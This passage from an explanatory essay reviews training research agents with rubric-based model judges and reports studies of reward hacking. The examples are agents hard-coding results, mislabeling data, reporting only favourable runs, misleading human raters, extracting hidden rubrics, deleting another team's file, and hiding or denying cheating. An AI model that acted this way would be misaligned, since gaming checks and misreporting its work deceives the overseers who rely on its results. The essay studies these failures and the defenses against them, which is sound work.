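One task comes from a paper claiming that extra "peephole" connections help networks learn precise timing. To earn full marks for implementation, an agent has to build the network with and without peepholes and train both on the same timing problem, though it can use fewer runs than in the paper. It earns half marks if it uses the same standard network for both versions, because the comparison then doesn't test peepholes. It earns zero if it trains only one version.

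Under the same rubric, an agent whose scaled-down experiment gives a different result can still earn full marks for the claim if it shows the comparison and clearly states the caveat.

The judge is Codex, running GPT-5.5. It spends up to ten minutes in the agent's workspace, where it has the original figure, the code with its history, and a full record of the attempt. It can rerun the code to check that a result is real. It then scores each of the five dimensions from 0 to 1, and the average is the reward.

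Suppose an agent builds a network by hand, instead of training it, so that it produces the right plot. The judge might give 1.0 for resemblance, 0.9 for the claim, 0.1 for implementation, 0.5 for effort and 0.3 for integrity. The average is 0.56, more than half the available marks, because the high scores for resemblance and the claim offset the low scores for implementation and integrity.

Judgments vary from one run to the next, so Falck and colleagues averaged three per attempt, which reduces random variation but not mistakes the judge makes every time. They measured the variation by scoring 16 groups of eight attempts eight times each, both with this judge, which used a task-specific rubric, and with a simpler one that used the same general instructions for every task. Three judgments with the rubric were about as reliable as eight without it. Averaging m independent judgments divides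 the variance of the noise by m, so a single judgment with the rubric had about three-eighths the noise variance of one without it, relative to the real differences between attempts.

### Credit for individual turns

The judge also estimates how much each turn mattered. Training multiplies the advantage of every token in turn k by a weight u_k, scaled so that

Σ u_k n_k = Σ n_k

where n_k is the number of tokens in the turn. The scaling moves credit between turns without changing the total.

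Suppose an attempt has three turns of 100, 300 and 600 tokens, and the judge rates the first turn three times as important per token as the others. The scaled weights are 2.5, 0.83 and 0.83. If the attempt's advantage is +0.4, each token in the first turn gets +1.0 and each token in the other two gets +0.33.

The judge gave the most credit to turns in the early and middle parts of an attempt, where the agent makes most of its important decisions, and to turns in which it delegated work to Codex. When Falck and colleagues removed the credit weights late in training, the reward collapsed after about 50 updates, though this was a single comparison. The main run used equal credit and one judgment per attempt for its first 490 updates, and used the weights and the three-judgment average only for the last quarter of training, so they may matter most once the agent has learned the easier lessons.

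These weights are never negative, so a good turn in a failed attempt loses probability along with the bad ones unless its weight is near zero. Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *DRACO*, deal with this by making the weight depend on whether the attempt did well. Their judge marks each criterion as passed or failed and names the steps responsible. The quality of a step is

Q = p / (p + f)

where p and f are the numbers of passed and failed criteria that cite it. In an attempt with a positive advantage, the step's weight is Q. In one with a negative advantage, it is 1 − Q. A step cited by three passed criteria and one failed criterion therefore gets a weight of 0.75 in a good attempt and 0.25 in a bad one, before scaling.

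They tested this on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents complete tasks using nine apps. The table gives the percentage of tasks that a 27-billion-parameter model completed on the standard test.

| Training signal | Tasks completed |
| --- | --- |
| No training | 69.4 |
| Real outcome, pass or fail | 80.0 |
| Fixed rubric, equal credit | 81.1 |
| Fixed rubric, credit by step | 81.9 |
| Rubric updated during training, equal credit | 82.1 |
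| Updated rubric, credit by step | 85.3 |

Training on the rubric's grades worked better than training on the real outcome, probably in part because the grades were finer than a single pass or fail. Some of the gain may also come from information from the judge, GPT-5.4, that the trained model lacked. When the model was its own judge, it completed 81.1% of tasks, barely more than when it was trained on the real outcome. On a harder test with unfamiliar apps, the full method completed 61.5% of tasks, only slightly more than the 59.9% from training on the real outcome. AppWorld tasks take tens of steps and don't involve experiments, so they are a much easier case than research.

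*Dr.Credit* (2026) applies a similar idea to agents that search for evidence and write reports. Each search earns credit for the new support it adds to each rubric item, so a second search that finds the same evidence earns nothing. Training combines this credit with a grade for the final report. The resulting agent beat the open research agents in the comparison on all four benchmarks.

### Faraday's results

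Falck and colleagues compared Faraday with Claude Opus 4.8 and with Codex running GPT-5.5, giving each agent eight attempts per task. Faraday's average score was higher than both of the others' on 73% of the machine-learning tasks and 60% of the tasks from other sciences. The second figure is a better measure of skill because Faraday was trained on the machine-learning tasks. Its 659 updates, at 10 tasks each, covered the 242 training tasks about 27 times, for a total of nearly 220 attempts at each task. On the tasks from other sciences, its average score was 6% higher than Claude's and 8% higher than Codex's.

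Faraday's leads are modest, but before training, the same model with the same tools was the weakest agent in the comparison. The researchers also had Claude rewrite Codex's instructions 24 times, using the judge's feedback on earlier attempts. The final version scored hardly better than the original and didn't close the gap with Faraday.

On the training tasks, Faraday's lead came from more thorough experiments, better support for the paper's claim and closer resemblance to the original plot. It only matched Claude on implementing the paper's method and on integrity, the two dimensions closest to good conduct. Falck and colleagues describe Faraday as the more rigorous scientist, and each of their examples is persuasive. In one, Faraday repeated each experiment five times and reported the spread, while the best Codex attempt ran each once. But they chose the examples from the tasks where Faraday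 led by the widest margins.

A small additional test allowed more time and hardware. Each agent had one attempt at each of eight new tasks, with up to eight hours and eight B300 chips per task. Faraday had the higher average score and beat Claude on five of the eight. An agent no better than Claude would win at least five about 36% of the time, so this is only weak evidence that the skill carries over to longer work. Nobody had checked the judge against experts on tasks of this scale.

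A further test used 20 imaginary versions of existing figures, and Faraday beat Codex on 19. Half of these versions kept the original paper's setting but changed its claim, usually to the opposite. For example, one replaced the finding that a correction step in a popular training method mattered with the claim that it was unnecessary. An agent that rediscovered the real effect would contradict the rewritten paper. A high score could therefore reflect honest reporting or skill at producing the requested result. Again, nobody had compared the judge's scores with experts' views.

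### How far experts agree with the judge

Nearly all of these results depend on the judge, so Falck and colleagues asked people with or working toward doctorates to rank attempts without knowing which agent had made them. In the first study, 19 people produced 76 rankings of six attempts each, across ten tasks. The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's τ:

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

where C is the number of pairs that two rankings put in the same order and D is the number they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated ones give about 0.

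| Comparison | τ | Pairs in the same order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rubric judge with itself | 0.66 | 83% |
| Simpler judge with itself | 0.46 | 73% |
| One expert with another | 0.30 | 65% |
| Rubric judge with experts | 0.19 | about 60% |
| Simpler judge with experts | 0.15 | about 58% |

The judge agrees with itself much more than it agrees with the experts. Experts often disagree with each other, which limits how well any judge could match them. But if the judge's and experts' scores reflected the same qualities and differed only through random noise, their agreement would be about the square root of 0.66 × 0.30, or 0.44. The actual figure is less than half that, so the scores probably reflect partly different qualities.

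This may understate how well the judge does on ordinary tasks, because the researchers chose the ten tasks on which the two judges disagreed most. When the judges ranked a pair of attempts in opposite orders, the experts sided with the rubric judge 63% of the time, though this could be due to chance (p = 0.109). The study supports the claim that the rubric makes the judge more consistent, but it is weak evidence that the rubric brings the judge closer to expert opinion.

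The second study tested whether experts agree with the judge when it strongly prefers Faraday. In cases where the judge had scored Faraday at least 0.2 points above both Claude and Codex, 11 people ranked the three attempts. They put Faraday first in 29 of 41 rankings (71%), compared with the third expected by chance. This suggests that experts usually agree with the judge when its margin is large. Because only these cases were included, Falck and colleagues say, the study can't show whether experts prefer Faraday's work on average.

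Judges do far better when they have a short correct answer to compare with. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained search agents on factual questions, using a cheap model to compare each answer with the known one. The cheap model agreed with a stronger model 97.6% of the time. The quality of an experiment is much harder to judge than the correctness of a fact, even when the judge has the original figure, and new research has no original figure to compare with.

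### What human ratings would cost

Trainers could avoid the mismatch by having experts grade every attempt. Falck and colleagues paid experts £150 per ranking, plus bonuses of £125 after a person's fifth and eighth rankings. At that rate, before bonuses, ranking all of Faraday's 52,700 training attempts would cost about £1.3 million in groups of six, or £2.6 million in groups of three.

That pays for one expert's opinion of each attempt. By the usual formula for averaging noisy ratings, at least five experts would have to do each ranking to be as consistent as a single judgment from the rubric judge, which raises the cost to between £6.6 million and £13 million. Using experts would also slow training down. If enough of them worked in parallel and each ranking took an hour, the 659 updates would need 659 hours of rating, or about 82 working days, whereas the attempts took less than 20 days.

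Slow research produces far fewer attempts to rank, so human ratings would cost less in total. A laboratory running 80 three-month projects at a time would have only 1,600 attempts to rank after five years, which would cost between £40,000 and £80,000 at the same price. A three-month project takes longer to read than a one-hour attempt, but even at ten times the price, the total would be under £1 million. A large laboratory could therefore afford human ratings for slow projects. Cost mainly rules them out for fast training, where judges are also easiest to check against real outcomes.

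Experts can also audit a judge without replacing it. Ranking a random 1% of Faraday's attempts would cost about £13,000 to £26,000 and would show whether the judge and the experts disagreed more as training went on. Falck and colleagues ran studies of about this size, with 117 rankings in all, but chose the tasks for other purposes.

### Grading plans before anyone runs them

A trainer can also avoid waiting for experiments to run by grading only the research plan. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a 30-billion-parameter model to write research plans that nobody had to carry out. They compare this to an adviser criticising a student's plan before the experiments begin.

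The training material came from published papers, including 6,872 machine learning papers from leading conferences. One language model read each paper and wrote examples, each with a research goal, a rubric and a reference answer. A second model selected the best example from each paper and cut its rubric to ten items. In one example, the goal is to improve the instructions that language models receive for using software tools. Some of its rubric items repeat requirements from the goal, such as full automation. Others come from the paper's solution, such as no longer revising the instructions once successive versions hardly change.

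This second kind of item is valuable for slow research because it turns some of what a team spent months learning about a project's requirements into a reward that takes seconds to compute. But it also ties the reward to the approach the team happened to take. A plan that solves the problem in a different and better way could lose marks for lacking the team's solution.

An untrained copy of the model graded each plan. For every rubric item, it listed which of seven general guidelines the relevant part of the plan broke, such as being specific or avoiding unnecessary cost. An item counted only if that part broke none of the guidelines. The reward was the share of items that counted, minus a penalty if the plan exceeded 750 words. The same model could write and grade plans because the grader had the rubric and the reference answer, which made checking a plan easier than writing one.

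Both the paper-specific items and the general guidelines made training more effective. In tests on a smaller model, scored by a stronger grader, Claude Sonnet 4, plans met 12.0% of the items before training and 29.7% after. Training without the paper-specific items reached 20.9%, and training without the general guidelines reached 19.8%. Training the model to imitate the reference answers lowered the score to 3.4%, because the model copied their style but started to miss explicit requirements.

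Goel and colleagues then had 25 machine-learning experts compare plans for 100 goals. Three experts judged each pair of plans, and each spent 45 minutes on it, for a total of 225 hours. The experts preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of comparisons, and the model's average score rose from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10. The table shows how often they chose its plan on each question.

| Question | Chose the trained model's plan |
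| --- | --- |
| Better meets the requirements | 77.1% |
| Likely to lead to better results | 73.4% |
| More thorough and sound | 72.5% |
| Clearer to carry out | 43.7% |
| More feasible, with less needless complexity | 36.4% |

The plans got more thorough but also more complicated. Goel and colleagues attribute the added complexity to the grader, which was poor at detecting unnecessary cost and effort. Its scores also kept rising after a stronger grader's scores had stopped improving, so the researchers used an earlier version of the model.

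A panel of three leading models agreed only weakly with the experts. Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.297. For a choice between two plans, that means they agreed on roughly two-thirds of the pairs. Goel and colleagues argue that such grades are noisy for a single plan but useful on average. Training averages over many grades, but this removes only random errors. A grader that consistently overlooks needless complexity will still push every plan in the same direction.

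The study is good evidence that a model can learn from rubrics to write plans that experts like. The skill also carried over between fields. On machine-learning goals, the panel scored a model trained only on medical papers 15% higher than the untrained one. But nobody ran the experiments, so the experts' finding that the plans would lead to better results is a forecast.

### Guiding attempts that last for days

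An expert who reviews a long attempt only after it ends may find that an early mistake ruined the rest. In *Interaction As Intelligence Part2*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe APOLLO, a system that lets people correct an agent while it works. They used it on 18 machine-learning research tasks, such as filtering training data or designing a reward, where attempts could run for more than 30 hours.

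Two people supervised Claude Sonnet 4's attempts. They could read the agent's actions, files and terminal output at any time. The system held any advice they sent until the agent finished its current step, so neither side had to wait for the other. They might check every ten minutes while the agent wrote a training script, then every six hours while the script ran, and they could leave the agent alone overnight. Fu and colleagues asked them to teach general lessons, such as reading a software package's documentation to find the right settings, instead of giving the agent those settings.

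The researchers then used a simple rule to remove actions that caused errors from the records, and a language model to remove other bad actions, such as those that went against the human advice. They trained a second model, GLM-4.5, to imitate the remaining actions. Unlike reinforcement learning, this supervised training needed no reward for the whole attempt. The table gives average scores on 20 test tasks, where 0 matches a simple baseline and 100 means beating the reference solution.

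| Model | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| GLM-4.5, untrained | 11.85 |
| Trained on attempts without human advice | 12.66 |
| Trained on guided attempts, bad steps left in | 18.46 |
| Trained on guided attempts, bad steps removed | 21.86 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.01 |

The model trained with guidance scored 73% higher than the version trained without it, although the paper's abstract gives the improvement as 28%. Almost half of the difference came from five tasks on expanding training data. On those, learning from unguided attempts reduced GLM-4.5's average from 25.49 to 6.87, while learning from guided ones left it at 23.27. So part of the benefit came from people stopping the model from learning Claude's bad habits. The test tasks were also fairly similar to the training tasks, since 10 of the 18 training tasks drew on the same papers as the test, though with different assignments.

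The trained model also became more patient, which helps in slow research. In one task, the original GLM-4.5 checked on a job after 30 or 60 seconds and stopped it while the software was still loading. The trained model waited longer and let the job finish. On average, the original model's results stopped improving after about four hours of work, while the trained model's kept improving until about 16 hours.

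Two people could guide 18 attempts but not tens of thousands. *ScienceBuddy* (2026) suggests a way to get more training from the same human effort. Researchers work with an agent on their own problems, and a language model turns each session into a practice task and a rubric with weighted criteria. The agent then trains on variations of the task without the researcher. The practice tasks still have to be short enough to run many times, but they would reflect what researchers asked for in real projects.

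## The case that early grades reward work that only looks good

A grader who scores research before anyone knows whether it will hold up has to rely on signs of quality, such as a clear figure, a control experiment or an honest list of limitations. Among human researchers, these signs usually go with good work. Reinforcement learning can make them unreliable, because it makes whatever raised the grade more likely. If imitating a sign of quality is easier than doing the work behind it, training will tend to favor the imitation, which researchers call reward hacking. The agent doesn't have to intend to deceive anyone. If it happens to write a more confident conclusion and gets a slightly higher grade, the next update makes confident conclusions more common, whether or not the data support them.

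Agents trained on code can game their tests too, for example by writing the expected answers into a program, but checking for this is quick and takes little effort. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) set programming problems that were easy to cheat on and found that a language model was highly effective at spotting clear-cut cases. A program that only looks right usually fails a good test within seconds, and the next training update makes the agent less likely to write that kind of program. A developer who suspects a new trick can write a test for it the same day.

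In slow research, a mistake in the grades can stay hidden until the real results arrive. Faraday's training episodes took less than 20 days, so a laboratory could complete about 36 of them while waiting two years for real outcomes. If its judge overvalues confident conclusions, each episode could make the agent more prone to them.

The harm from these early grades depends on how far training can go before higher grades stop reflecting better work. Researchers have measured this in settings where they knew the work's true quality immediately but did not use it in training.

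### Measuring overoptimization

The standard early measurement comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). They wanted to compare the score that training raises with what people prefer, but collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much. In place of people, they used a large reward model, a network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. They trained smaller proxy models on 90,000 of the large model's comparisons, then trained a language model to score highly on one of the proxies and tracked its scores from both that proxy and the large model.

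The proxy's score kept rising, while the true score rose at first and then fell. For reinforcement learning, this formula fitted the true score well:

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in the true score. The distance d is how far training has moved the model from its starting point, calculated as the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. α reflects how well the proxy guides training at first, and β reflects how quickly that guidance gets worse.

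The true score peaks where log d = α/β − 1. With illustrative values of α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, the peak is at log d = 1.5, or d ≈ 4.5.

| Distance d | Gain in true score (standard deviations) |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | +0.50 |
| 2 | +0.72 |
| 4.5 | +0.90 (peak) |
| 8 | +0.67 |
| 12.2 | 0 |
| 15 | −0.62 |

At a distance of 12.2, the model is no better than before training, although its proxy score would have risen steadily. The gain on this curve always falls to zero at about 2.7 times the distance at which it peaks.

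A riddle from the same paper shows the effect on a single question. A model wrote many answers to "What is full of holes but still holds water?" and the one with the highest proxy score was selected. The top answer out of 10 was a sponge. The top answer out of 100 was a description of a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score than the sponge but a lower true score. Results on a single question are erratic, though. With 30,000 answers, the top one was a pothole, and its true score was slightly higher than the sponge's.

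Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the true score mainly to answers unlike those the proxy learned from. For example, a proxy may learn from ordinary answers that longer is better, then keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Random noise in the proxy can't explain the fall. If the proxy equals the true score plus normally distributed noise, the true score keeps rising with the proxy, only more slowly. When the noise varies as much as true quality does, half of each gain in the proxy is a gain in the true score.

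Larger proxies and more data reduced the problem, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A laboratory that finishes 80 projects a year would need 50 years to make 2,000 comparisons if each one used two new projects. It could reuse projects across comparisons, but each comparison would then add less information.

Making the language model five times larger didn't make the peak come earlier. That is mildly reassuring about more capable agents, but Gao and colleagues caution that their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and that the curve may not hold for models that can. Later researchers found the same rise and fall in methods that train on human preferences without a separate reward model, according to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026).

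### Raters who accepted more wrong answers

The 2022 experiments took their true scores from a model, so they couldn't show whether training also leads models to fool people. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with about 150 hours of human evaluation. In RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, a model trains on a reward that imitates human ratings.

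The experiments used two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens and a question with two possible answers, then chose one and argued for it. In the programming task, it wrote a program to solve a hard problem. The program counted as correct if it passed all the benchmark's tests for that problem, an average of 34.

The raters for the reading task were 35 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, who had three minutes per question. The raters for the programming task were ten students with Python experience, who had ten minutes per program and could write tests and run the code. Raters were paid more for correct judgments. They judged answers to 250 questions per task, from before and after training, without knowing which version had written each answer.

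The rewards were ordinary stand-ins for human judgment. One reading model trained on a reward learned from people's ratings of similar arguments, and another trained on a reward learned from general preferences between chatbot answers. The programming reward required a program to pass only the two simplest tests, because raters in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests of their own.

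| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Raters' error rate, before → after | Wrong answers accepted, before → after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' answers were hardly more correct after training, so nearly all the extra approval was undeserved. In the first setting, raters did worse than they would have by guessing. Raters put at least as much effort into judging the trained models' answers as the untrained models' answers. In the reading task, they used the full three minutes for both versions, and in programming, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

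The reading models got better at inventing plausible evidence, picking quotations that helped their case and keeping a wrong argument consistent. The programming model wrote tangled code that was harder to read, so raters relied on their own tests, and its incorrect programs often passed them. On one problem, its program passed 26.8% of the benchmark's tests and the untrained model's passed 58.3%, yet only the untrained model's program failed the rater's tests.

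Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness. Those models became more accurate, and when they were wrong they misled people far less often. This is the most important result for slow research, because a laboratory still waiting for outcomes can't use correctness as the reward.

The effect probably won't be the same size with expert reviewers. The raters had about three minutes for a 5,000-token passage, which takes about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary speed. The models were small, with 7 billion weights, and the programming result comes from only ten raters (p = 0.049). But reviewers of a three-month project will also have far less time than the work took, and the reading task suggests that a model can learn to exploit that.

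### Gaming model judges

More recent experiments replace human raters with models that grade answers against a rubric. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model with 7 billion weights to answer medical and scientific questions. In some runs the judge was GPT-4o-mini, a weak and cheap model. In others it was GPT-OSS-120B, which agreed with stronger judges on about 92% of criteria. A panel of three leading models from different companies then graded the same answers against the same rubrics, but the panel's grades were not used in training.

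After every 25 updates, the study measured how much of the credit the model had just started to earn on new criteria was rejected by all three panel members.

| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, later training therefore taught the model mostly to earn undeserved credit. The model's score on a separate medical benchmark peaked after 200 updates and had lost a quarter of its gain by update 450, while the judge's scores gave no sign that training should stop. The stronger judge prevented most of this.

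The two judges made the same kinds of mistakes, although the weak one made about seven times as many. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, gave credit for claims the answer never stated, and accepted statements on the right topic in place of the specific point required, in roughly equal shares. A research judge that made the first mistake might see error bars and give full credit for "repeats the experiment and reports the spread" when the agent had run the experiment once.

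Even a judge that applies the rubric correctly can reward worse work if the rubric leaves something out. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three models compare a model's medical answers from before and after it was trained with the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it judged without the rubric. On a seven-point scale, completeness had risen by 1.07 points, while factual correctness had fallen by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

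About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for containing something, and less than 9% penalized errors or unwanted material. It is easier to list what a good answer should include than all the ways it could go wrong. Research rubrics probably have the same problem, since it is easier to write down "includes an ablation" than to check that a result "doesn't rest on a lucky choice of dataset." However, this imbalance has only been shown to correlate with the decline in quality, and nobody has tested whether rebalancing the rubrics would fix the decline.

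Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added known biases to a judge, such as a bonus for answers that praise themselves. In six of eight settings, the score with the bonus kept rising while the score without it stalled or fell. One model scored 42.8 on a medical benchmark before training, 47.4 after training with the unbiased judge, and 36.1 after training with the bonus for self-praise.

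Gaming began between update 68 and update 478. It tended to begin earlier when the rewarded feature already correlated with good answers, probably because ordinary training first made the feature more common. The pattern rests on only six cases, but it is a bad sign for research, where graders look for features that usually accompany good work.

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026), cheating took hold only on hard problems, where a cheating answer is often the only one in its GRPO group that the judge accepts, and so gets a large advantage. Three-month research projects are probably hard in the same way. But the researchers first had to teach their small model some of the cheating patterns, and when they didn't, no cheating took hold in 300 updates.

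The effect thus persists with newer judges and rubrics, at least for small and medium-sized models. Mahmoud and colleagues found that undeserved credit rose about as much for models with 14 and 32 billion weights as for those with 7 billion. These experiments are weaker evidence about the largest models, which might game judges more skillfully but might also be trained more carefully and with better judges.

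### What gaming looks like in research

Several of the attempts that Falck and colleagues compared with Faraday's are examples of research that only looks good. One task tested whether improvements discovered by a self-improving coding agent also helped other agents. The comparison agent skipped the search and wrote the supposedly discovered agent directly into the code. In another task, an agent playing Minecraft was meant to learn skills and then use them on new tasks, but Claude supplied a library that already contained the skills needed. Both attempts could produce a figure that looked right without testing the claim.

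A subtler case involved a model that predicts the forces between atoms. The experiment was supposed to train the model at low temperature and test it at high temperature. Codex generated both sets of data with the same code, which had no setting for temperature, but still labeled them on its graph as if the temperatures differed. Someone who saw only the graph would have drawn a conclusion that the data couldn't support.

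Reporting only the most favorable run is harder to detect, because every number in the report can be genuine. Suppose an ineffective method has a 5% chance of giving a positive result in any one run. An agent that tries 14 variations has a 51% chance of at least one positive result. If it reports only that run, the grader sees a clean experiment and would need the full record of attempts to discover the problem.

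Claude and Codex had not trained against the Faraday judge, so these examples show what a research judge must catch, but not whether training against one causes the behavior. In everyday coding, serious cases appear to be uncommon. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real sessions and found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in around 2% of them, or roughly 170 sessions. A reward that favored such reports would make them more common.

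### How often current agents cheat

In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Each rate is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. The rates ranged from 0.8% to 62.8%. The table gives some of them, and the highest comes from Faisal (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

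| Model | Company | Runs with cheating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Cheating here includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. Faisal describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage and deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using.

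These rates measure how agents behave, not why. A high rate might come from training on tasks with exploitable rewards, but it might also come from misunderstood instructions or poor judgment. The low rates show that capable agents can complete ordinary tasks with little detectable cheating, which is evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning makes cheating unavoidable. They are weaker evidence about research judged on its appearance, because Gray Swan can count only the cheating it recognizes.

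Rates also depend heavily on how a task is worded. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (Hoang, 2026), a model from OpenAI's Astra line had to show its own ability at chess. It used a chess engine in all 20 attempts and never disclosed this. When the instructions defined "your own ability" as relying on its own reasoning, it did not use the engine in any of five attempts, and it lost.

Asking agents whether they cheated isn't a dependable check. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that five leading models all cheated when the UK's AI Security Institute tested them on cybersecurity tasks, and that most wouldn't admit it when asked.

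### Hiding or changing the rubric

Hiding the rubric, as in Faraday's training, prevents an agent from copying the criteria, but the agent can still learn from its grades what graders generally like. The models that Mahmoud and colleagues trained saw only the questions and still learned to earn undeserved credit. The programming model in the study by Wen and colleagues likewise passed raters' tests that it had never seen.

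An agent may also search for the grading rubric. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites METR, an organization that tests AI models, which found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at an early set of programming tasks. It sometimes made elaborate efforts to extract the rubric from the testing software. Hiding a rubric therefore requires keeping it off any machine the agent can reach.

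Changing the rubric during training makes it harder to game. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each update, so that the agent can't rely on any one of them. This reduced the gap between the training judge and a stronger judge, and raised the stronger judge's scores by up to 3% on one benchmark and 7% on another. The gains are worth having because the method adds almost no overhead, but it can't supply criteria that the rubric lacks. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair rubrics before training starts, which could add some of the missing criteria if the designers know what to look for.

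### Judges that rerun the code

A judge that can rerun the code, as Faraday's can, is a strong defense against invented numbers and hard-coded results. Access to the full record of the attempt also helps against selective reporting, because it shows how many experiments the agent ran.

Running code is less useful when the judge doesn't know what to test. The student raters could run the trained model's programs for up to ten minutes but still accepted 47.9% of the wrong ones. Rerunning an experiment can confirm that the code produces the reported result, but not that the finding will hold on other data or at a larger scale.

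Longer projects take longer to check. Faraday's judge had up to ten minutes to check an attempt of up to an hour. At that ratio, checking a three-month project would take up to 15 days. A laboratory could instead have the judge repeat a few randomly chosen experiments, which would give the agent some reason to make all of its experiments reproducible.

Catching a cheat may not stop other agents from cheating if they can see it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran experiments with 20,111 agents that shared records of their work. When an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat, 34% of the agents that saw it still cheated, compared with 94% when the cheat had been accepted. These agents copied what they read rather than learning to cheat through training, but a laboratory whose research agents share notes would face the same problem. Such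 a laboratory would do better to remove rejected work from the shared record than to label it as rejected.

### A different judge for testing

A laboratory can detect some gaming immediately by grading a sample of work with a second judge not used in training. If the training judge's scores rise and the second judge's don't, the model has probably started to exploit the training judge. Goel and colleagues used this sign to choose an earlier version of their research-planning model.

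The second judge has to differ from the first in its rubric as well as its model. In the medical experiment, the three panel models preferred the trained model when they used the rubric and the untrained one when they didn't, so a new judge with the old rubric would have missed the decline. Faraday's main results have this weakness because the same kind of rubric judge produced both its training reward and its test scores. The experts' rankings are better evidence that its improvement is real, though they covered only attempts that the judge already strongly preferred.

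Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't require a second judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how likely it would have been to write the same answers without it. During useful training, the difference between the two likelihoods shrank because the model was learning to meet the rubric's criteria without seeing them. Under the weak judge, the difference stopped shrinking at about the time the panel's scores peaked. A laboratory could use this sign to decide when to stop training without waiting for real outcomes. But the panel used the same rubric, so the sign would probably miss whatever the rubric leaves out.

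### Fresh human audits

People can correct a judge during training by grading the agent's newest work. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit of doing this repeatedly. If a laboratory divides training into k equal stretches and builds a new proxy from fresh feedback for each, the final true score rises by

β · d · log k

With the earlier illustrative values, training to a distance of 8 with one proxy gains 0.67. With a new proxy halfway, each stretch of 4 gains 0.89, for a total of 1.78. This assumes that each new proxy is as good as the first and that the distances add up, neither of which the researchers tested. If each new proxy requires real research outcomes, the laboratory might get only one every two years. Expert opinions arrive much sooner, which is a good reason to use them for most updates of the judge.

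Auditors need enough time to avoid being fooled. Wen and colleagues point out that developers who check a few examples could be misled just as their raters were. Auditors also need enough cases. Suppose experts reject 10% of the work that the judge approves early in training and 20% later. It takes about 100 audits at each stage for the difference to reach twice its standard error. If 80 three-month projects run at a time, each set of 100 audits would take more than one full batch.

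Researchers can be particularly good auditors of attempts to reproduce their own work. Falck and colleagues asked researchers about Faraday's attempts to reproduce figures from four papers they had written. Some praised Faraday for following the method faithfully and simplifying it inventively, while others found a test problem too easy or the code needlessly convoluted. Such comments reveal weaknesses that a rubric could miss, but few people know a new research question that well.

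### Judging in hindsight

Falck and colleagues suggest that judging whole attempts may give an agent less to exploit than a fixed test does. The designer of a test must decide in advance what counts as success, and the agent can search for any way to meet that definition. A judge that reads the attempt afterward can penalize a trick nobody foresaw. Falck and colleagues observed more rigorous behavior from Faraday than from the other agents, but say it remains to be seen whether this kind of training reduces reward hacking at larger scale.

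The suggestion is plausible for obvious cheating. When an agent writes results directly into its code, a judge with the full record can see what it did, even if no rubric item mentions it. But the judges in the medical and science experiments also read finished answers, and the models still learned to exploit them. The judges' weaknesses did not change during training, and the mix of mistakes that the models exploited hardly changed either.

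Faraday's judge also has only limited hindsight. It is given the outcome of the attempt, but in new research that wouldn't include whether the finding later held up. A judge given the replications and failed follow-ups from the next two years would be much harder to fool, but its grade would arrive two years late.

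## The case for learning more from each long episode

If the most reliable grade for a project arrives two years late, a laboratory can at least try to learn more from each project it finishes. An ordinary training update makes no direct use of the measurements, error messages and dead ends the agent came across.

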